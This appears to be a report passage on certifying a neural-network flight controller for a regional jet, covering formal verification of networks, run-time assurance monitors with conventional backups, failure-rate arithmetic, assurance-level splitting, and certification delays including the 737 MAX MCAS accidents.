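| Off | On | None, because x cannot be below 0 and above 1 | None |

The command never exceeds 1, so the property holds for every x in the region. A third neuron could be on or off in each of these four cases, giving eight, and n neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. The small pitch controller, with 128 neurons, could have up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Checking such a property is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

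In practice, verifiers can skip most of the cases. If x only ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, neuron a is always on and neuron b is always off, so the verifier has no cases to split. A verifier therefore calculates the neurons' ranges first, splits on a neuron that could be either on or off, and recalculates. Each split narrows the other neurons' ranges and often fixes many more of them as on or off. Narrow input regions are much easier to verify than wide ones because more neurons are fixed from the start.

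### The collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu had stored the correct advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified hardware. They then trained 45 networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes.

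Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes in the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft, then scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier verifiers built for neural networks had handled only 10 to 20 neurons.

The Reluplex program extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems. It starts with values that may break the on/off rule at some neurons and repairs them as it goes. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, it needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

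| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 disproved | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
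| Advice is consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a nearby aircraft approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Disproved | 11 hours |

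The last counterexample was a real error, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 other disproofs arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. Katz and colleagues judged this behavior acceptable, so the mistake was in the property.

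They also tested whether the advice stayed the same when the inputs changed slightly. The proof took six seconds for a small region around one input and four hours for a region ten times wider in every direction.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which drew eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The rules now allow 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days. MathWorks also teaches users of its commercial software to do these proofs through a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

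Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems included an image classifier with 138 million weights. Levy and Perl put the limit for exact proof at a few thousand neurons, which is out of date for small regions of possible inputs. However, the questions about large image networks usually concern slight changes to a single picture. Even on questions of this kind, α,β-CROWN left about 5 per cent of 60,000 unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, although the six networks had been trained to make proofs easier.

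A flight controller needs proofs over a much wider region. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verifiers for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that none could both scale up and guarantee an answer. Researchers had proved selected properties of such networks, but not that a network agrees with its intended policy on every possible input.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds. A company could deal with rounding by proving a slightly stricter property, with a margin larger than the difference between the trained and installed networks. It could guard against a faulty verifier by using a tool that writes out its proofs for a separate program to check. The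 competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs.

### Proofs for a network that flies the aircraft

Engineers can judge a piece of collision advice by itself, but few elevator commands are right or wrong in isolation. The proof therefore has to cover the whole loop, in which the network moves the elevator, the aircraft and the air respond, and the sensors send the new state back to the network.

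Reachability analysis does this with sets of states:

1. Start with a set, such as every combination of airspeed from 140 to 150 knots and pitch angle from 2 to 4 degrees.
2. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every state it could reach by the next command.
4. Repeat for the required time, and check that none of the sets includes an unsafe state.

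The exact sets soon become too complicated to calculate, so the program uses simpler, slightly larger ones, and the excess can build up. Suppose an error x starts between −1 and 1, and the network corrects it by −0.5x at each step, which halves it. A crude program stores the ranges of x and the correction separately, without recording that the correction depends on x, so it calculates that the next error lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the real error is at most 0.001, but the calculated limit is 58. Better programs keep track of the dependence, though they rarely remove the excess completely.

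*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four such programs performed on 12 control problems, all with controllers of fewer than 1,000 neurons.

- **Quadrotor.** The network had three layers of 64 neurons, like the Delft racing drone's. Two programs proved that it would settle close to its target height within five seconds, one in 33 seconds and the other in almost an hour. The proof covers starting positions up to 0.4 metres off in each direction, but only if the drone starts perfectly level and is not rotating.
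- **Spacecraft docking.** Reinforcement learning produced this controller, which must obey a speed limit that depends on distance. Simulated runs looked safe, but no program could prove it for the full range of starting speeds.
- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The network gives a command every 0.02 seconds, about as often as a jet's inner loop might. Only one program succeeded, after the starting ranges were cut to 40 per cent of their width.
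- **Simplified aeroplane.** Three programs showed that the controller breaks its limits within two seconds. The model has a mass of 1 and no separate aerodynamic forces, so it is far simpler than a regional jet.

How a controller is trained affects how easy it is to verify. In a robot navigation problem, one program took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and about two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

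### Barrier certificates and the aircraft model

Reachability analysis covers a limited time. A barrier certificate has no time limit. It is a function B that gives every state a number, and Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define it by three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every permitted starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
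- Where B is positive, it may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing as B reaches zero.

An aircraft that starts with B at zero or above can then never reach an unsafe state. Suppose that a flight starts with the pitch angle θ within 10 degrees of level, that anything beyond 25 degrees is unsafe, and that the controller makes θ change at −0.5θ degrees per second. A suitable certificate is

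B = 400 − θ²

It is at least 300 at the start and at most −225 in the unsafe states. Its rate of change is −2θ × (−0.5θ) = θ², which is never negative, so the proof holds.

A gust could push the nose up at 12 degrees per second. At 20 degrees, where B is zero, the controller lowers the nose at only 10 degrees per second, so the angle would keep growing and B would become negative. The original proof was mathematically correct, but its model of the air did not include such a gust.

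Developers often train the certificate as a second neural network alongside the controller. A verifier checks the conditions, and any counterexamples are added to the training data. Henzinger and colleagues warn that finding and checking a certificate takes exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. A simple check that needs 100 points for one variable would need 10²⁴ for twelve. They propose checking the certificate in flight, only for the states that the aircraft could soon reach, so that the certificate acts as a kind of monitor.

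A more accurate model can also change whether the same network is proved safe. One problem in the 2026 comparison involves VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, in an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below. The programs proved that the two would stay at least 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but disproved it for a pilot who always chose the worst one. Timing can matter too. Three programs proved that a pendulum controller was safe when it updated its command 20 times a second, but a fourth assumed continuous control and found a failure.

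A company can allow for an imperfect model by adding a range of possible errors to the equations. One of the 2026 problems, which models a simple vehicle, includes a disturbance of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. A jet would need allowances for gusts, ice, weight and worn actuators, each of which makes the calculated sets larger and the proof harder. Engineers would also need flight data to show that the allowances are wide enough. A proof based on the Delft team's simulator would not have covered the errors that made the team's drone crash.

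### What a proof can contribute to certification

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets applicants use formal proof in place of some testing. The table shows what a proof could do for the pitch controller.

| The applicant has to show that | What a proof offers |
|---|---|
| The network meets a written requirement | Evidence for every input in the region, if the proof allows for rounding on the flight computer |
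| Small changes of input do not cause large changes of command | A guaranteed limit on the change |
| The network does nothing unintended | Evidence against the specific behaviours that engineers thought to rule out |
| Catastrophic failures are rare enough | Evidence that the network causes none within the proof's assumptions, but no estimate of how often flights break them |
| The training data represent real flights | Nothing |
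| Each weight traces to a requirement | Nothing |
| The requirement itself is right | Nothing, although a counterexample may expose a mistake |

Collins Aerospace has contributed three networks to VNN-COMP that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. One of the properties to be checked could be adapted to flight control. It requires that when an input moves in a certain direction, the output does not move the wrong way. For a pitch controller, a command to raise the nose faster should never reduce nose-up elevator. Collins regards checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step toward showing that a network has no unintended functions.

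Proofs also save time after retraining. New weights invalidate the old proof, but a company can rerun the verifier in hours or days, whereas a record of failure-free flying takes years to rebuild.

Proof would help most with the correctness part of the safety argument that Paul and colleagues built for a runway system, and with some of the hazards in its innocuity part. It cannot establish intent, which is whether the requirements capture what people want. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the FAA-sponsored report of June 2026, reviewed verification methods and concluded that the field needs better ways to manage uncertainty in AI models. It examined verification together with run-time assurance and contingency plans, and recommended more research on real-time monitoring. That recommendation makes sense for flight control,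 because onboard equipment can respond when the aircraft leaves the conditions that a proof covers.

People still have to judge which properties to prove. Suppose the company proves that the network never commands more than five degrees of nose-down elevator below 1,000 feet. The limit is meant to keep the jet from diving into the ground, but a pilot recovering from a stall has to lower the nose and might need more than five degrees. The proof would succeed, and the jet could crash because its controller stayed within the limit. ACAS Xu's engineers could check their properties against a table of correct advice, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such table, so the company would have to rely on pilots and engineers to notice when a property forbids a manoeuvre the jet needs.

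## Limiting the controller with a monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance avoids the hardest question about a neural network, whether every command it could give is safe. The learned controller flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks it, and a trusted backup takes over before a bad command can do lasting harm. The company then has to show that the monitor and backup work, and engineers can write and review both using ordinary methods. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the "most likely near term path" to certifying advanced control systems until researchers can prove more about neural networks.

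### Predicting whether the aircraft can still recover

In the regional jet, the system would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and outputs an elevator command.
2. The monitor calculates where the jet would be if it followed that command until the next check.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still recover the jet from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the elevator. If not, a switch disconnects the learned controller and the backup flies.
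5. Once the jet is well inside its limits again, the monitor may return control to the network.

The monitor has to predict the aircraft's path because an aircraft can be within every limit when it is already too late to recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time.

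For a jet descending at speed v, suppose the backup needs t seconds to take effect and can then accelerate the jet upwards at a. The height lost before the jet levels out is

v × t + v² / (2a)

A jet descending at 100 feet per second loses about 410 feet before it levels off, assuming a one-second delay followed by an upward acceleration of half a g (16 feet per second squared). It drops 100 feet during the delay and about 312 feet during the pull-up. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the jet gets that close to the ground.

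Engineers can work out in advance which states the backup can recover from, for example with a barrier certificate. This is often impractical for a complicated aircraft, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state at every check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. The manoeuvre also has to end in a safe state. A car can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle, but a circling airliner still has to land before it runs out of fuel, so its backup has to be a complete flight controller.

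This arrangement of an unverified controller, a monitor and a verified backup is called the Simplex architecture. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by checking its commands during operation. In its F-16 case study, a group of aircraft flown by neural networks provably avoided collisions with one another, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends entirely on the checking software. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural network after a takeover and retrains the network in operation. The retraining would not suit an applicant for certification, because regulators want to start with fixed networks.

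### Fallbacks that have flown

The best-known example in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has no neural network. It has been on US Air Force F-16s since 2014, and the controller it monitors is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. Auto GCAS rolled it level, pulled up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

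Its designers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment it depends on has failed. Its only manoeuvre on the F-16 is a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, which pilots already know from training. It also waits long enough for an alert pilot to pull up first. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the designers decided that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would come later than an alert pilot's own. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

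Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they learned that it was 98 per cent reliable. If that means it prevents 98 of every 100 collisions, it is excellent protection for a pilot who seldom needs it. But two failures per 100 would be far too many if the safety case for an unproven controller depended on the monitor.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that kept learning in flight to help it cope with simulated damage, such as a stuck tail surface. The networks added corrections to a conventional control law, and the aircraft could return to its standard flight controls. This shows that a crew can test even online learning when a proven system is ready to take over. But because this was a research aircraft flown by test pilots, NASA did not have to show that the fallback would fail at most once in a million uses.

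### The ASTM practice

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns the idea into requirements that an applicant can adopt. ASTM is a US-based standards body, and it wrote the practice for unmanned aircraft, though it says that parts may suit crewed ones. The practice covers any "complex function" that lacks the usual assurance, including machine learning, and surrounds it with four trusted parts:

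- An input manager checks the incoming data. It rejects values outside the possible range and compares related measurements with each other.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold set inside the true limits, to leave time for recovery.
- A switch makes sure that exactly one source is in command.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft within its limits.

The company also has to work out the conditions in which both the monitor and the backup work, because the protection applies only there. If the backup can recover the jet at 110 to 320 knots and the monitor can detect trouble at 130 to 340, the company may use the learned controller only between 130 and 320 knots.

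Another attraction is that the company can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and the backup again, because neither depends on how the network works. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes an FAA employee and a Boeing engineer, explained the reasoning behind the revised practice. The FAA employee's involvement shows that the regulator is interested, but not that it would accept the method for an airliner.

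### One failure per million demands

Suppose the learned controller in the jet needs a takeover once in 1,000 flight hours, and that the jet would crash without one. If q is the chance that the monitor or the backup fails when needed, crashes from this cause happen at a rate of

q / 1,000 per flight hour

To stay within one in a billion, q can be at most one in a million.

A network limited by a monitor and a backup is much easier to test than the network alone. Showing that takeovers happen at most once per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 flight hours without one, whereas testing the network alone would take 3 billion. Showing that the monitor and the backup fail at most once per million demands takes 3 million successful takeovers. If each lasts 30 seconds, that is 25,000 hours of simulation, or about ten days for one simulator running at 100 times real speed. The result is reliable only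 if the simulator is accurate and the dangerous situations are well chosen.

Not everyone would accept a figure of one in a million for software. The British nuclear guideline that Littlewood and Strigini cited would allow no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands. At that figure, the network could need a takeover no more than once in 100,000 hours, and the company would have to fly about 300,000 hours without a takeover to show that the network meets this limit.

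Hardware failures count against the allowance too. Suppose the monitor's computer fails silently once in 100,000 hours, and the crew tests it before every two-hour flight. On average, it will have failed one in every 100,000 times the jet needs it. That alone is ten times the allowance, so the jet would need a more reliable computer or a second monitor.

Shared sensors do more damage. The calculation multiplies the two rates, which is valid only if the monitor is no likelier to fail when the network does. A blocked airspeed probe could make the network fly wrongly and make the monitor judge the result safe. If s is the share of takeover situations in which one fault misleads both, the crash rate becomes

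[s + (1 − s) × q] / 1,000 per flight hour

| Share of demands in which one fault misleads both | Crashes per flight hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | At the limit |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | Twice |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million | 100 times |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 times |

Improving the monitor's software would hardly change the last two rows. If the jet had only one airspeed probe, the design would fail because no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The usual remedies are to use different kinds of sensors and check them against each other, as in ASTM's input manager. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a US Air Force hazard analysis, lists common-cause scenarios of this kind.

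Auto GCAS does nothing when a sensor fails, because bad data could make it, for example, roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible when an alert pilot is flying. If a learned controller were flying, switching off the monitor would remove the protection just when the network might be receiving the same bad data.

### Splitting the assurance level

The learned controller's DAL matters even more than these figures, because EASA at first excludes neural networks at DAL A or B. When a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts, ARP4754B allows a company to split the requirement between them. One part can be at DAL A and the other at C or higher, or both can be at B.

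In the jet, a crash requires an error in the network and an error in either the monitor or the backup. Both combinations of errors have to satisfy the rule.

| Learned controller | Monitor | Backup | Allowed by the split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | A | Yes |
| C | A | B | No, because the controller and the backup are at C and B |
| B | B | B | Yes, but EASA excludes a network at B |
| D | A | A | No, because C is the minimum |

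A DAL A monitor can allow the learned controller to be developed to DAL C, provided the backup is also at DAL A. The effect of a network fault must also be no worse than major when the monitor and the backup both work, so a single bad command must not be able to put the jet beyond recovery before the next check. Finally, the parts must be independent in their requirements and development. If the monitor's predictions came from the same aircraft model as the training simulator, a mistake about ice in that model could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

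The split saves the company little work. The backup is a complete conventional controller at DAL A, which is what the jet would have had without the network. The company would certify the backup first and then add a monitor, a switch and a network at DAL C.

EASA accepts ARP4754B, with adaptation, for assigning levels down to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the network. It allows no reduction for items inside that constituent, so the company cannot justify a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system. The company has a better argument if it adds an independent conventional monitor. EASA's wording seems to allow that argument if the monitor and the backup are outside the constituent, but nobody appears to have tested this reading in an approved project.

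EASA's concept paper also recommends monitors with a traditional backup, but as an extra layer of protection against the risk that remains when a company cannot fully explain a network or complete its learning assurance. A company cannot use them to make up for gaps in the safety assessment. Even if EASA accepted the split, both EASA and the planned joint standard would still exclude reinforcement learning.

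### What a cautious monitor costs

A monitor has to allow for what its designers don't know about the aircraft. If they assume a two-second delay instead of one in the descent example, and a backup that pulls up a quarter less strongly, the takeover height rises from about 410 feet to 620. For a jet on a normal approach, descending at 700 feet per minute, the same assumptions would put the takeover height at about 30 feet, roughly where pilots raise the nose to land. During landing, the monitor would need a different rule or would have to be inactive, as Auto GCAS is.

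The F-16 can start its recovery late partly because it can pull 5 g. Engineers normally design large airliners for 2.5 g, which leaves 1.5 g of upward acceleration after supporting the aircraft's weight, compared with 4 g for the F-16. From the same rate of descent, the airliner loses about 2.7 times as much height in the pull-up. Its monitor would therefore have to intervene earlier, and would more often do so when nothing was wrong.

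Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring that must keep its position and speed within set limits. The region they can prove safe covers about 69 per cent of the permitted combinations, though they note that a larger safe region exists. If an aircraft with twelve variables lost the same share for every pair of variables, only about 10 per cent would be left. Better methods recover some of the loss, but the lost states lie around the edges of the permitted range, where learned controllers have had their clearest advantage.

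False takeovers are also hazards, because a sudden change of controller can jolt the aircraft or surprise the crew at a bad moment. If engineers rate that effect as major, takeovers, whether justified or false, may happen only about once in 100,000 hours. The example above allowed one per 1,000 hours, which would be 100 times too often. That rate is acceptable only if takeovers are smooth enough to count as minor. At that rate, 100 jets each flying 2,500 hours a year would have 250 takeovers a year.

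Moving the threshold closer to the true limit reduces false takeovers but makes the monitor more likely to miss a necessary one. ASTM asks designers to state an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the controller and the backup. A filter can instead intervene gradually, changing the network's command only as much as necessary. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter generally needs more computing power and a more complicated design, which would make a DAL A monitor harder to verify.

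### Storing the network's mistakes

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, describes a fallback that needs no prediction in flight. A team from the German Aerospace Center trained small networks to imitate a simplified version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance tables, compared them with the tables at every stored point, and listed the points where the networks were wrong. In flight, the software checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

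| System | Points checked | Network correct | Network and list together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal advice | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MB |
| Vertical advice | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 MB |

The full tables need at least 4 gigabytes. A poor network only makes the list longer, so in this design it is no less safe than a good one. There is also no hidden test set, because the network has to memorise a known table rather than generalise.

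The guarantee covers only the stored points. The vertical system has 65 values of relative height across 16,000 feet, an average spacing of 250 feet, and the software rounds every real situation to the nearest point. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but on a coarser division of a reduced problem. The team estimates that the full ACAS X specifications would have far more points, so these sizes don't predict those of a certified product.

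The method suits functions that already have a table of right answers. The pitch controller has 10¹⁸ combinations of inputs, so even a network that was right on 97.77 per cent of them would leave about 2 × 10¹⁶ mistakes to list.

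## Working out how much of the delay comes from learning

Certification would take years even if the regional jet's controller contained no neural network. EASA certification of a large aircraft usually takes five to seven years, and several recent American projects have taken longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Using a learned controller also adds an obstacle, mainly where a failure would be severe. Comparisons with conventional aircraft under the same civil rules and with learned controllers under other rules help to separate the causes.

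### Approval times without learning

| Project | Starting point | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A350-900 | Application, November 2009 | September 2014 | 4 years 10 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | Application, January 2012 | March 2017 | 5 years 2 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 7 | Start of test programme, 2018 | August 2026 | About 8 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | Public launch, June 2017 | October 2026 | 9 years 4 months |
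| Boeing 777-9 | Application, December 2013 | None by November 2026 | Almost 13 years so far |
| Joby air taxi | Application, November 2018 | None by July 2026 | 7 years 8 months by then |

The times are only roughly comparable because they start from different points, and even official dates can conflict. EASA's (2025) data sheet for the A350 gives November 2009 as the application date, but EASA's 2014 announcement, as carried by International Airport Review, gave 2007. For the 777-9, one notice in the Federal Register gives 6 December 2013 and another FAA notice gives 30 September 2018. The second date may reflect a renewal, since applications to change a large aircraft's certificate expire after five years unless the company renews them.

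The A350 shows that new flight software does not have to slow certification. EASA issued about 40 special conditions for it, some after the first approval. One covers flight envelope protection, software that stops the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits. Airbus could show compliance with these conditions by familiar methods, and the approval took just under five years.

The 737 MAX is the most useful case because its versions share most of their design. The MAX 8 took about five years. The MAX 7, the smallest version, took about eight from the start of its flight-test and analysis programme, according to Airways. The MAX 10 gained approval nearly a decade after its unveiling (Associated Press, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026), and Boeing (2026) counted nearly 1,000 test flights. One cause of the delay was an engine anti-icing system that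 could overheat the engine inlet, which Boeing had to redesign. Another came in September 2026, when the FAA held back the MAX 10 to review a software problem and gave no timetable (Pope, *FAA delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software*, 2026). It approved the aircraft 22 days later.

The 777-9 is still awaiting certification. According to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, an article on the German site airliners.de, the latest delay is due to the pending approval of its engines. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* expected yet another delay in November. An aircraft cannot enter service until every part has passed, so one unresolved item can delay it even when thousands of others are finished.

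Electric air taxis are a closer comparison for a learned controller, because the FAA had no ready-made rules for them. Joby applied in November 2018, and the FAA did not publish the final airworthiness criteria for its aircraft until March 2024, more than five years later. In July 2026 Joby still had work to finish before it could start the flight tests that count towards certification, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. China's regulator was faster, certifying EHang's pilotless two-seat air taxi in October 2023, less than three years after accepting the application.

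Garmin's Autoland, which works by written rules, shows how conventional automation gets certified. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts automatically if the pilot stops responding. It picks a runway based on weather, fuel and runway length, reports its actions to air traffic control, lands and stops the engine. Garmin unveiled it in October 2019 and the FAA approved it on the Piper M600 in May 2020, so most of the certification work must have come before the announcement. Six years later the FAA was still approving it one aircraft model at a time, most recently on the Epic E1000 AX.

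Autoland is also an easier case than a controller that flies all the time. It takes over when the people aboard would otherwise probably die, so a failed landing leaves them little worse off. It would be more dangerous for Autoland to start when nobody needs it, and Garmin could guard against that with ordinary switches and warnings.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The slowdown after 2018 happened mainly because Boeing had rated a hazard too low. The software involved followed a few simple rules and had no learned parts.

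Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In steep turns close to the stall, the engine housings produced extra lift that pushed the nose up. Pilots would then have needed less force to pull back on the control column, but certification rules require the force to increase. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

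The hazard assessment went wrong in stages:

1. In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when two kinds of sensor agreed that the aircraft was in a steep, hard turn. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major.
2. In 2016, test flights showed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two conditions. MCAS now depended on a single sensor of the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two activations could take the tail almost to its physical limit.
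3. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it, so the limit applied to each activation and not to the total.
4. Boeing kept the major rating. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.
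5. Boeing's simulator trials for the rating moved the tail but left out the other effects of a faulty sensor: a stall warning that shakes the column, and disagreement between the pilots' airspeed and height displays.

The major rating let MCAS depend on one sensor. A catastrophic rating would have forbidden it.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to work out what was wrong, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The pilots' manual had not described MCAS. The FAA then ordered airlines to remind crews how to switch off the tail's motor. It estimated that about 15 more such crashes could happen over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed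 after a similar sensor fault, killing all 157 people aboard. The crew had switched off the motor but could not turn the tail back by hand at high speed.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide that month, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The corrected MCAS compares two sensors, activates once per event, and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column.

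An applicant with a learned controller faces the same questions that MCAS raised about authority, shared sensors and pilots' reactions, and regulators now check the answers more closely. MCAS was simple enough that investigators could explain each of its commands after the crashes, which they could not do for a large neural network.

### The 2020 law, issue papers and staffing

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Four of its changes affect the time a project takes.

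- **Disclosure.** A manufacturer must give the FAA the details and failure modes of any system that can change a large aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. Boeing would now have to disclose MCAS in full. A learned controller that picks headings would fall under the same duty.
- **Delegation.** The FAA lets approved employees of manufacturers make many of its findings, and it had left much of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing. For critical features, it must now check the assumptions about pilots itself before it delegates.
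- **Company staff.** The FAA has tightened its oversight of the employees who act for it, and has set out how to report a company's interference with their work, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*.
- **Cockpit alerts.** New airliners certified after December 2022 needed a modern system for ranking warnings, which the 737 lacks. Congress later exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, on condition that Boeing fitted other improvements to the whole MAX family. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the October approval triggered these new requirements.

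Nobody can say exactly how many months the law added, because the pandemic, the anti-icing problem and the loss of a door plug from a MAX 9 in January 2024 all affected the same projects. The gap of about three years between the MAX 8 and the MAX 7 is a fair rough figure for the combined effect of everything that changed in between.

Issue papers cause a different kind of delay. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work for a new kind of aircraft. The G-1 paper settles which standards form the certification basis, the G-2 paper deals with how the company shows compliance, and the G-3 paper covers the environment. The G-1 stage takes longest because the company proposes criteria, the FAA asks for data, and the exchange repeats. A learned controller in an otherwise ordinary jet would need less of this exchange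 over its certification basis, since the FAA expects the existing rules to suffice. It would probably need much more over its means of compliance, because no DAL A method exists for learned controllers.

More staff would shorten the queue, but the FAA's engineering staff is growing slowly. The agency hired 60 safety engineers, who evaluate designs, in the 2025 fiscal year and planned to hire 90 in 2026. Over ten years it expects to hire an average of 75 a year and lose 66, a net gain of nine a year. The number of safety inspectors, who oversee airlines and factories, fell in 2025, when the FAA hired 338 and lost 424.

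The FAA's expertise may matter more than its headcount. The agency lists neural networks as a technology for which it needs advanced skills, and it competes for engineers with the air taxi companies it regulates. New safety staff average 46 years old when hired, so most bring long experience of conventional aircraft. They can probably judge a control law with two gains well, but fewer will have trained a neural network.

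### Attempts to speed up certification in 2026

Politicians in Washington want faster approvals. On 30 September, transport secretary Sean Duffy blamed difficult certification for the lack of new designs from large manufacturers and warned that China would overtake the United States. *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* reports that he also argued private investors would not pay for innovation if approval took a decade. The table partly supports his argument, although the A350 took about five years under equally strict European rules.

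According to Inman and colleagues, a Senate committee passed its version of the bill that would require stable policy on common issue-paper subjects on 22 July, with three recorded votes against, while the House version still awaited action in committee. Most of the bill concerns air taxis and similar aircraft. The FAA would have to publish expected times for each stage, including its own replies to applicants, and clearer rules on which findings it can delegate.

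The bill would do little to speed up certification of a learned controller. The Senate committee made the timelines non-binding, and the FAA could leave out complex issues at its sole discretion. Stable policy would cover subjects that come up often, and neural networks in flight controls rarely do. The main benefit would be indirect, if engineers spent less time on routine questions.

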